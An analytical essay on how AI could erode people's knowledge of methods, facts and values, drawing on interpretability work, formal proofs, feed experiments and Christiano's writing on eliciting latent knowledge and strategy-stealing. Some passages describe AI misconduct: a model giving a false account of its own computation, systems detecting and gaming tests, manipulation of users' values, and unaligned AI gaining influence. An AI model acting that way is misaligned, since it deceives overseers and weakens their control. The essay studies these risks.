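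Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a certain function using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code has a somewhat different argument and uses five, which gives a weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. If the proofs are distinct, a mathematician who works through the paper is studying an argument that the computer never checked.

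For manuscripts without a Lean proof, the result itself is in doubt. Quanta Magazine estimates that about a third of the October results came with formal proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

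These corrections don't give an error rate, because nobody had checked the whole collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A reliabilist would want this too, because judging how reliable the model is requires knowing its failures as well as its successes.

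Many mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee of truth. Bañuelos (2026) writes in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than twenty Fields Medal winners signed a statement expressing concern about solutions detached from human understanding. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one reader of the October release found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

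People can sometimes recover the understanding, but slowly. Bañuelos says Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found. At that pace, one pair of mathematicians would need about ten years for 372 results. The model spent, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on each.

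Mathematicians had accepted proofs they couldn't fully follow long before this. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, spans tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine writes that no human had fully understood it. When the startup Axiom Math formalised it in November 2026, the company reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians had been right to trust the result. They had relied on many specialists who each understood a part, as people do with most large institutions.

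None of this helps Bob. Lean works because people can state a theorem exactly and because its checker rejects an invalid proof, however persuasive it sounds. Nobody knows how to state "this advice will help create the society Bob wants" in a form that a machine could check.

### Reading the computation

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network, identified features that respond to recognisable things such as numbers ending in 6, and altered some of these features to see whether the output changed as expected. One path through the network estimated the sum, and another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the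 paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

The model's description is a good account of how a person adds. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain sums from text people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Its explanation is also an output, and training can make an explanation convincing without making it true. A false explanation of a sum is harmless, but one about the choice of a curfew would matter a great deal.

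The same work is also evidence that people can learn how a model computes its results. The researchers caught the false explanation because they could examine the computation itself. But their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is a tiny task with a known answer. To explain the curfew in the same way, a researcher would have to find features for things like public fear or political risk, and would have no schoolbook method to compare the result with.

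### Code that nobody reads

Some opacity arises outside neural networks, even in source code, which a trained person can read. Software companies commonly ask a colleague to review each proposed change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer with AI. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

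The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The volume of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

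The percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes was also growing. If the figures start from comparable periods, then for every 100 changes at the start there were later about 310, and the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to 99.

The company may have lost little by this. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and so did a rough measure of follow-up repairs. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that both measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable setting because it did not limit spending on the tools. But they mention that review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues. An automated reviewer may catch as many bugs as a person would and still leave fewer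 people who know how the product works.

This is the milder kind of opacity in Humphreys's terms. The code is in an archive, and the company could hire more reviewers or slow down. It has little reason to, because its target is the number of merged changes, which goes up whether or not a person has read them. Christiano wrote that repairing the system would eventually become too hard for human reasoning. At this company, people began to lose track of the method well before that point because there was too much to read.

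### Editors, feeds and institutions

Another commenter, Ofer, joined the 2020 exchange between Clarke and Shah over whether machine-learning systems are harder to inspect than people. He thought Shah's comparison with human brains missed the point. To him, it seemed easier to understand why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, especially since one can question the editor or consult other editors. So replacing even one person with an algorithm could make decisions harder to explain.

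Shah and Ofer seem to have had different levels in mind. Shah's claim is strongest for the computation. Researchers can copy a model, rerun it and alter its parts, which they can't do with an editor's brain, and the work on 36 and 59 shows what they can learn this way. Ofer was asking for the reasons behind an act, and the same study shows that a model's stated reasons may be false. People's can be too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. The editor's advantage may therefore lie less in self-knowledge than in having colleagues who know the trade and can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense.

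They also disagreed about what AI systems would replace. Shah expected AI systems to be replacing individual workers while people could still prevent the failure. He thought it would probably be too late to act once they were replacing whole institutions. He also expected the systems to communicate in ordinary language and divide work into separate parts, which would keep their organisations fairly easy to understand. Ofer worried that an AI advising a chief executive and another advising a regulator might influence each other through channels nobody recognises as communication. He added that systems trained to behave in roughly human ways would have to compete with systems trained purely to increase profit or the time users spend.

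Clarke doubted that institutions would keep their current structure, even if AI systems began by replacing individuals. Human organisations start people at the bottom and promote them as they learn and earn trust. An AI "CEO" could copy its parameters to the "intern", so competition might favour a structure that people find much harder to understand. Shah thought it more likely that companies would copy specialised systems, each something like a graduate in one subject. He admitted that his case for expecting about as much interpretability as today was "not a particularly strong argument".

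The software company that He and colleagues studied fits Shah's picture quite well. Its work still arrives in separate changes, written in languages its engineers can read. By spring 2026, almost a third of those changes received no human review.

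## Knowing what one values

If a resident can't say whether she prefers 500 burglaries with a curfew or 1,000 without one, she doesn't know what she values. Writers on AI use similar words for several other conditions, some of which involve no ignorance.

A person may be unable to write her values down as an objective for a machine to pursue. She may not know what she would want after informed reflection, free from manipulation. Outside pressure may have changed her values, so that after five years of curfew she likes empty streets. Or she may have come to care about the measure itself, and feel pleased when burglary reports fall even if burglaries don't.

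### Values nobody could write down

In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a method for finding the best solution under many constraints, used a computer to plan his diet. He told his wife that he would eat whatever it prescribed. As he recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990), the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Further corrections didn't help much, and he ended up on an ordinary diet.

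Dantzig rejected the vinegar at a glance. He knew his values well enough to judge a menu, but he couldn't give the computer a rule that would judge every possible menu as he would.

No person or society has ever fully written down what it values. Laws and constitutions are partial attempts, and judges spend much of their time on cases that the drafters didn't foresee. This inability is one reason people hand proxies to machines at the start of the whimper story. AI can make the inability more harmful, for example by following bad instructions that a human cook would have questioned. But the ability to state one's values in full can't be what people lose as the story goes on, because they never had it.

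### What people would want on reflection

Vinegar by the gallon is an easy case because people have plenty of experience with food. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, worried about cases where they have none. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on and on inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of similar problems, and he thought even an aligned AI could trigger them. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop. It might also search for whatever people like most and find something that exploits a weakness, as a very addictive game does.

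In a discussion of a related post, Dai imagined a player who discovers that a game on her powerful computer has evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she switch it off? Does it help if she saves the game first, even if she never plans to resume it? What if identical creatures live in other copies of the game? Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere. Dai thought the player had little reason to trust her gut feelings here, because they developed in a world without such creatures.

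One commenter argued the opposite, that reflection is the dangerous part because it can lead people to a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people, even though they instinctively feel that this is wrong. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should act as checks on each other. He added that this can fail because both may err in the same direction.

Christiano, who also took part in these discussions, agreed that some situations make people judge badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he regarded this as a separate problem from intent alignment, and he asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Dai answered that it had changed his picture of human judgement. He had thought of people as generally sensible, with occasional bugs, but now suspected that they were sensible only within a small range of situations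 and unreliable almost everywhere else, though neither he nor Christiano had a way to measure that range.

People can have a poor understanding of their own moral opinions even in familiar conditions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a paper form. A concealed trick then reversed the meaning of two statements, and the researchers asked participants to explain their answers. About 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Some may have read carelessly, and a tick on a form isn't a deep commitment. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that people had a clear view of their own values before AI.

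There may also be less to know than the phrase "what she would want on reflection" implies. A resident may end up for or against the curfew depending on whether she thinks about safety or freedom first. If no way of reflecting is more valid than the others, there is no fact about what she would want on reflection.

The more plausible danger is therefore that AI raises new questions about values faster than people can settle them, while institutions act on whatever answer is easiest to measure. AI is unlikely to destroy a complete knowledge of values that people once had.

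### When the values themselves change

Let *V*<sub>t</sub> be what a resident wants at time *t*, and *B*<sub>t</sub> what she believes she wants. She is ignorant of her values if *B*<sub>t</sub> differs from *V*<sub>t</sub>. Her values have changed if *V*<sub>t+1</sub> differs from *V*<sub>t</sub>. Either can happen without the other. For example, the values of the resident who has come to like the curfew have changed, but she will correctly say that she likes it if someone asks her.

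If a publicity campaign produced her new taste without her realising it, she may still not know what she would want after reflection that nobody had manipulated. But people can keep even this knowledge while their desires change. Many gamblers know that slot machines have hooked them and that they would be better off without the craving.

Dai's second neglected problem was deliberate attacks on people's values. He expected many AI systems to work for different owners, each of whom could gain by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction. He thought the attackers would have the advantage because they can easily check whether a target has accepted the new values, so their systems can learn from trial and error. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful argument, and nobody knows how to score success at that. Winning Bob's vote differs from helping him decide in the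 same way. *What failure looks like* thanks Dai for sharpening a version of this contrast, between persuading someone and helping him figure out what is true.

Even so, the two disagreed over whether such attacks belong in the story. In the comments on the 2019 post, Dai listed dangers the post had left out, including AI propaganda that leaves everybody effectively insane. Christiano classed this with problems that aren't about intent alignment as such. Dai replied that it looked to him like an extreme case of getting what one can measure. Both have a point. The attacks use the same technique as the story, but solving intent alignment wouldn't stop them, because an AI system that manipulates voters on its owner's orders is doing what its operator wants.

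### Caring about the measure

Values can also change without an attacker. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one way in *Value Capture* (2024). A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate her decisions. His examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes on social media, citation rates and grade averages.

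Nguyen discusses research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because schools differed in their missions and nobody had ranked them all. After a magazine began publishing rankings, many applicants assumed they wanted the highest-ranked school that would accept them. A ranking is easier to reason with, and much easier to justify to one's parents, than a vague hope of becoming a good lawyer.

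Nguyen objects that these applicants have outsourced a decision about what to care about. An institution designed the ranking for its own purposes and for everyone at once, so it is unlikely to suit any particular person well. A captured applicant may know what she values now, such as attending the school ranked fifth rather than the one ranked ninth, but she has not worked out what she wanted from law in the first place.

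Developers hope to close the proxy gap by bringing the score closer to what people care about. Value capture would also close it, but by moving what people care about towards the score. If residents came to care about a low number of burglary reports for its own sake, a police force that suppressed reports would be giving them what they want. A survey of their satisfaction would find no problem, and only someone who still cared about burglary itself would see one.

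### Do feeds change what people want?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, claims that software has already been changing people's preferences on a large scale. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that an algorithm that chooses what social media users see in order to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict, rather than just showing them what they like. He suggests that this pushes users towards political extremes, because extremists are more predictable.

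Suppose a feed will show a reader 100 items. If it shows her a varied selection, she clicks on 10% of them, for a total of 10 clicks. If it shows her only angry partisan items, she clicks on 5% of the first 20, but seeing them raises her click rate on such items to 20%. The first 20 items then yield one click and the other 80 yield 16, for a total of 17. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the whole sequence will therefore choose the angry items, while one that picks each item for its immediate chance of a click will choose the varied selection, because its click rate is higher at the start.

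So Russell's mechanism depends on how far ahead the system optimises. Many feeds mainly rank posts by the reactions they are likely to get right away. That weakens his argument, but a company that compares versions of its feed over several weeks may still keep the one that changes its users, even if no version optimises that far ahead. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told Russell in a 2019 public exchange that the company had stopped maximising clicks years before. But Facebook still had to maximise something, and changing users might have helped with that too.

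The largest experiments at first seemed to count against Russell. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their views on issues and their feelings about the other party were no more or less polarised than those of users who kept the algorithm. Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, used emergency measures against untrustworthy news during part of the study, so the comparison algorithm wasn't quite the usual one.

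A later experiment suggests another reason for caution. For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions, for example on policy priorities and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If feeds have lasting effects like this, Guess and colleagues couldn't detect those effects by switching the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years.

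Reordering a feed can change feelings as well. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to show 1,256 users of X more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After ten days, the users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

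These experiments show that a feed can change political attitudes, at least on X, but they don't confirm Russell's mechanism. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content, which is different from making users predictable, and they found no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. Opinions about a criminal investigation are also largely beliefs about facts. The shift in policy priorities comes closest to a change of values, but nothing suggests that the users were wrong about what their priorities had become.

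### Asking a chatbot who is right

Unlike a feed, which only selects what people see, a chatbot can tell them what to think of their husbands. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

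The study distinguishes three ways an assistant can lead someone astray. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If the assistant convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland, it distorts her view of reality. If she knows about the endangered species but gives in to pressure to put economic needs first, against her own values, it distorts her value judgement. If she has the facts right and her values are unchanged, but she submits a comment written by the assistant that doesn't express her position, it distorts her action.

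The researchers couldn't observe people's values directly, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, "severe" means that the user systematically hands over moral judgement, for instance by saying she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. Anthropic reports severe potential in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, about 8%, while the rate for software development was below 1%.

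Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answer. The assistant would call a partner toxic or narcissistic, or say that the user had to leave. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings may therefore encourage it to give such verdicts.

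The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements in the main sample.

That zero is weak evidence, as Sharma and colleagues point out. A reader can spot a false belief in a transcript by comparing it with the facts. If a user cancels subscriptions because she thinks an intelligence agency is stalking her, a reader can recognise the delusion even though she doesn't. There is no such outside standard for a distorted value judgement, so the researchers had to rely on the user later expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation. This method can detect attempts to change a user's values that failed or wore off, but it would miss successful ones, because a user whose values had really changed would have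 no regrets to express.

The study also can't show lasting change, because it looks at single conversations and has no record of what users valued beforehand. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential did rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether use of the assistant had changed or different people were leaving ratings. The ratings by language models are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

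It isn't clear that the users who asked "am I wrong" were unsure of their values. Some may have wanted to know a fact, such as whether their partner was lying. Others may have known what they valued and wanted someone to agree with them. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to interview people before and after months of use, and ask what they think of the advice once they are no longer upset.

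### Institutions have always shaped values

Parents, churches, schools and armies have always shaped what people want, often on purpose. No adult's values are free of outside influence. If influence alone meant that values were not a person's own, nobody would have any values of their own for AI to corrupt.

A common reply is that the new influence is optimised. A village priest gives one sermon a week and has a rough idea of how people received it, whereas a feed can test thousands of variations and keep those that work. This matters because, as Dai argued, an ordinary environment may contain a few things that exploit weaknesses in people's judgement, but a search through millions of possibilities is much more likely to find them. The difference is still one of degree, since advertisers and political campaigns were testing their messages long before machine learning.

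Optimisation can't be the whole objection. A programme that helps smokers lose the desire to smoke and an advertisement for cigarettes are both meant to change what people want, and the programme may have been tested just as much. Most smokers who join the programme want it to succeed, while few people would sign up for a course designed to make them start smoking.

One test of an influence on people's values is whether they endorse it, but their answer can depend on when they are asked. A child who hates piano practice may be grateful for it at thirty, but the victims of a successful propagandist end up grateful too, so later gratitude is not enough. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed a better test: whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to it. The pianist can learn how her parents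 got her to practise and still be glad. A resident who discovers that the police invented burglaries to frighten her into liking a curfew may well feel differently about it.

Feeds do poorly on a simple version of this test. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm favoured angry posts that made users feel worse about their political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. They had clicked on things they didn't want to see more of, but they knew this about themselves, so the feed hadn't yet removed their ability to object.

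Outside influence is normal, so the objection defeats any argument that treats influence as a harm in itself. But it doesn't justify influence that people would reject if they saw how it worked.

### The uncertain elites

In the whimper story, intellectual elites feel "genuine ambiguity and uncertainty" about whether things are good or bad. Of all the story's passages, this one most suggests a loss of knowledge about values. The elites may be uncertain because they lack facts, like a resident who wonders whether burglaries really fell. Better information would help with that, but not if they lack a standard for judging the facts, like a resident who knows that burglaries fell but can't decide whether the drop is worth a curfew.

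The next sentences give three reasons for the uncertainty. First, people really are getting richer for a while, so the elites have something good to weigh against their worries, whether they lack facts or a standard. Second, in the short term, the forces taking control from humans look much like corporate lobbying, or like employees who serve themselves instead of their employers. This points to missing facts, because the elites can't yet see an important difference. Third, there are legitimate arguments about whether the long-term purposes of AI systems are really so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Ranking purposes takes a standard, but the text calls the AI systems' purposes "implicit", so the elites first have to find out what those purposes are.

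On balance, the passage is better read as describing a lack of facts, mostly about direction, than the lack of a standard. A missing standard matters only in the comparison of purposes. The words "genuine" and "legitimate" also make it unlikely that Christiano meant elites with manipulated values.

The elites might also be uncertain as a group even if none of them is uncertain individually. Suppose the city has three options: no curfew and 1,000 burglaries (A), a curfew and 500 burglaries (B), or cameras everywhere and 700 burglaries (C). A third of the residents rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The city has no majority ranking, even though every resident knows what she wants. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. To resolve it, the residents would need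 a decision procedure they all accept, since better statistics or deeper self-knowledge wouldn't help.

Clarke and Shah encountered a real version of the elites' problem in 2020. Clarke had cited predictive policing algorithms that are biased against people of colour as an example of short-term incentives leading institutions astray. Shah questioned whether this was a clear example, and imagined someone with complete power, who could take long-term effects into account, choosing between lower crime and costs with a biased algorithm, and higher crime and costs with only human bias. Shah wasn't sure that people would choose the second "on reflection".

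Shah and Clarke both looked for facts to answer what sounds like a question about values. Shah said the answer might become obvious if he studied the research and the numbers. Clarke conceded that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice. He added that he would want to know how likely it was to become entrenched, or to set a precedent for using more capable systems later, which no survey of crime or costs could tell him.

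## How the three kinds of knowledge depend on and replace one another

To estimate how likely a biased policing algorithm was to become entrenched, Clarke would have needed to know something about how such algorithms work and why police forces keep them. His question about values therefore depended on a fact about the world, which in turn depended on the method. This kind of dependence is common, but people can sometimes make up for a lack of one kind of knowledge with another.

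### Where one loss leads to another

People who don't know how a system works can still know what it has done, unless they rely on the system itself for the information. From 2009, for example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust while the test lasted. Regulators didn't know about the software, so they were also wrong about the pollution. Then researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They couldn't explain the result, and Volkswagen didn't admit to the software until September 2015, but the road measurements had already exposed the pollution.

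The regulators had also run their own test, but the car could detect it. An automated police force that could identify which households were in a victim survey could similarly protect those households and neglect the rest.

False beliefs about the world can also distort what people conclude about their values. Suppose a resident would accept a curfew only if the city would otherwise have more than 1,500 burglaries a year. The true number is 1,000, but the police tell her it is 2,000. After careful thought, she supports the curfew. If she remembers her condition, the correct figure will change her mind. But if she has wrongly concluded that she values safety over freedom, the correct figure may not change that conclusion. Her neighbour, who objects to any curfew on people who have done nothing wrong, would oppose it whichever number he believed.

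Unclear values, in turn, leave people unsure what to measure. If residents can't decide whether they care more about burglary or the fear of it, the city may pay only for a count of burglaries. If they decide ten years later that fear mattered more, they can't go back and ask people how afraid they were at the time. But people can measure some things before they settle their values, since even those who disagree about almost everything in politics want to know how many infants die.

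### When one kind can replace another

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse and permanently give up many things AI could do for them. Approval is reasonable if the worst possible outcome is an expensive machine that doesn't work, because people can measure the result instead of understanding the method.

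Judging something by its results stops working when harm is irreversible or appears late. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans. They did well on the results people checked, because they cooled effectively, didn't burn and were hardly poisonous. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the chemicals would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so anyone who had waited for that measurement would have lost eleven years.

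Rapid adoption makes delayed harm worse. If one city adopts an AI system and the number of cities using it doubles every year, about 1,000 cities will be using it after ten years. A harm that takes ten years to appear would only then show up in the first city.

Knowledge of the method can also replace measurement when nobody can observe the result directly. In an election with secret ballots, nobody can check the totals by looking up how each person voted. Parties therefore send observers to watch officials seal the boxes and count the papers, and trust the result because their observers inspected the method. But this only works if the observers can follow the method, which is difficult with an opaque AI system.

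### Facts that training may not reach

In 2020, Christiano explained why training AI systems to tell people what they can't observe might not work. He called information *accessible* if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also provides it. All other information is *inaccessible*.

For example, developers can train a model to predict what a woman named Alice will say, because they can compare its predictions with her words. The model may rely on a detailed picture of her thoughts, but nobody can check a description of them in the same way. Christiano saw a similar gap between what a bank statement shows and how much money someone really has, and between whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. He wasn't sure about long-term predictions, since a model that is right about tomorrow may also be right about next year,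 but its developers can't count on that. Facts about direction may therefore be as hard to reach through training as through surveys.

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a society that has invented machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. It trains a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the model accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. That is enough for anyone who only wants to know where Mars will be. But they haven't learned the laws of motion, which they would need to launch a satellite because they have no past positions for it to train on.

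Christiano worried that people who relied only on accessible facts might lose out to AI systems that could plan with inaccessible ones. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily checked metric. The company would use up what it didn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and its ability to hire, and its code would become impossible to maintain.

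To use AI well, people need access to one particular kind of fact, whether a plan leads to a future that is good for them. But an AI system can become a dangerous competitor if *any* ambitious long-term goal is accessible. For instance, a system that has learned to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might extend that prediction to the next 50 years.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. Such a strategy might still work nearly every time. The theorem also doesn't rule out strategies that examine a model's internal computation, so inspecting how a model reaches its answers might help where checking the answers can't.

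### Leaving values for later

However, people may not need access to everything. In the appendices to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues argue that truthful answers to *narrow* questions may be enough. A narrow question, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", already means something to the person asking, and its answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. "Is this a good future?" is not narrow in this sense.

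People could find out whether they were really safe if they had truthful answers to narrow questions. Suppose a predicted video shows people living happily. They may be living normal lives, they may be actors, or the video may not come from the camera. A fake differs from normal life because someone has worked to make it look normal. As with the stolen diamond, people don't need to understand how the trick works to learn that there is one. Borderline cases matter little, because something has already gone wrong if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

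People who know they are safe and have room to become wiser can let their later selves work out what they want. In the meantime, AI systems protect them, meet their basic needs and keep their options open.

Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure for this. The AI considers several actions, each leading to a slightly different version of a person tomorrow. Today's person, *H*₀, picks the version she would most trust to make decisions, *H*₁. She can do so by asking ordinary questions, such as whether each version has eaten. *H*₁ picks *H*₂ in the same way, and so on. The AI predicts how this chain would go and takes the action that the last person in it, *H*<sub>n</sub>, would like best. Each person judges only one short step, but *H*<sub>n</sub> may understand questions that *H*₀ couldn't ask.

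The AI mainly has to realise that *H*<sub>n</sub> won't want to be powerless, and then gather influence that she can use for whatever she decides. It doesn't have to predict in detail what she will value.

Small errors could add up along the chain. If each daily step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending someone's thinking permanently off course, the chance of staying on course for 20 years is 0.9999<sup>7300</sup>, or about 48%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, since people without AI also make daily choices that affect who they will become. Accepting it is reasonable as long as AI doesn't make the individual steps more dangerous.

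### Keeping influence in the meantime

People can safely wait only if they don't lose ground to competitors whose goals are already settled. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) says that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would give them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. In game theory, "stealing" a strategy means using one that an opponent could have used. For example, an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that works for people could make the same investments and put the profits into different accounts.

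Christiano builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split into 99 groups with 1% each. If all 100 parties can use equally good strategies, then by symmetry each can expect 1% of future influence, so humanity as a whole can expect to keep 99%.

The argument depends on the total being fixed. A party with 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and people who care about the world can't copy that threat. This is one of eleven ways Christiano says the assumption could fail, and he considers a failure to align AI the most important of them. He offers the assumption as a plausible default and admits there is no clean argument for it.

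Dai objected that people may not know which resources are worth having. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is getting better positions, but she can only respond by letting a program of her own choose all her moves. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would search for useful resources in the same way as its rival, with the same knowledge of what will prove useful, so it wouldn't have to watch the rival and copy it.

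That is a good reply if people can trust their AI's report of what it has gained for them. But one of Christiano's own examples of a fact that may be inaccessible is who effectively controls a bank account. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore depends on truthful answers to narrow questions, or some other way to know that the influence is real.

In a later talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values might lose the competition even if people had solved alignment. He worried about "locust-like" value systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake. People who value beauty can delay spending resources on it, but they must spend some eventually, while a competitor that only wants to grow can reinvest everything.

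### Can people tell whether their reflection is free?

Postponing the question of values seems to require a value judgement now. Suppose one possible future version of the resident has joined a strict religious community and changed her mind about freedom. Today's resident has to decide whether her future self has grown wiser or been manipulated, and that depends partly on which influences she considers legitimate.

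A similar worry came up in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Mark Xu, one of its authors, explained that narrow questions were meant to give people a "locally understandable environment in which to deliberate". Charlie Steiner, a commenter, accepted relying on judgements that people are basically competent to make, but objected to assuming, until something goes wrong, that they are competent at every judgement of interest.

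Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow questions don't detect subtle manipulation. They imagine someone watching a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote her time to making paperclips, and she sees nothing wrong when she looks back at how she reached this decision.

Their best reply is that such manipulation is rare unless someone deliberately selects for it. Before she watches the advertisement, she has no strong preference among the thousands she might see instead. An AI could predict what she would think after watching each one. If nearly every version of her finds the paperclip project pointless, the version that saw this one advertisement is an outlier, and the AI can discount that version's opinion. This works even if nobody defines manipulation or notices that it happened.

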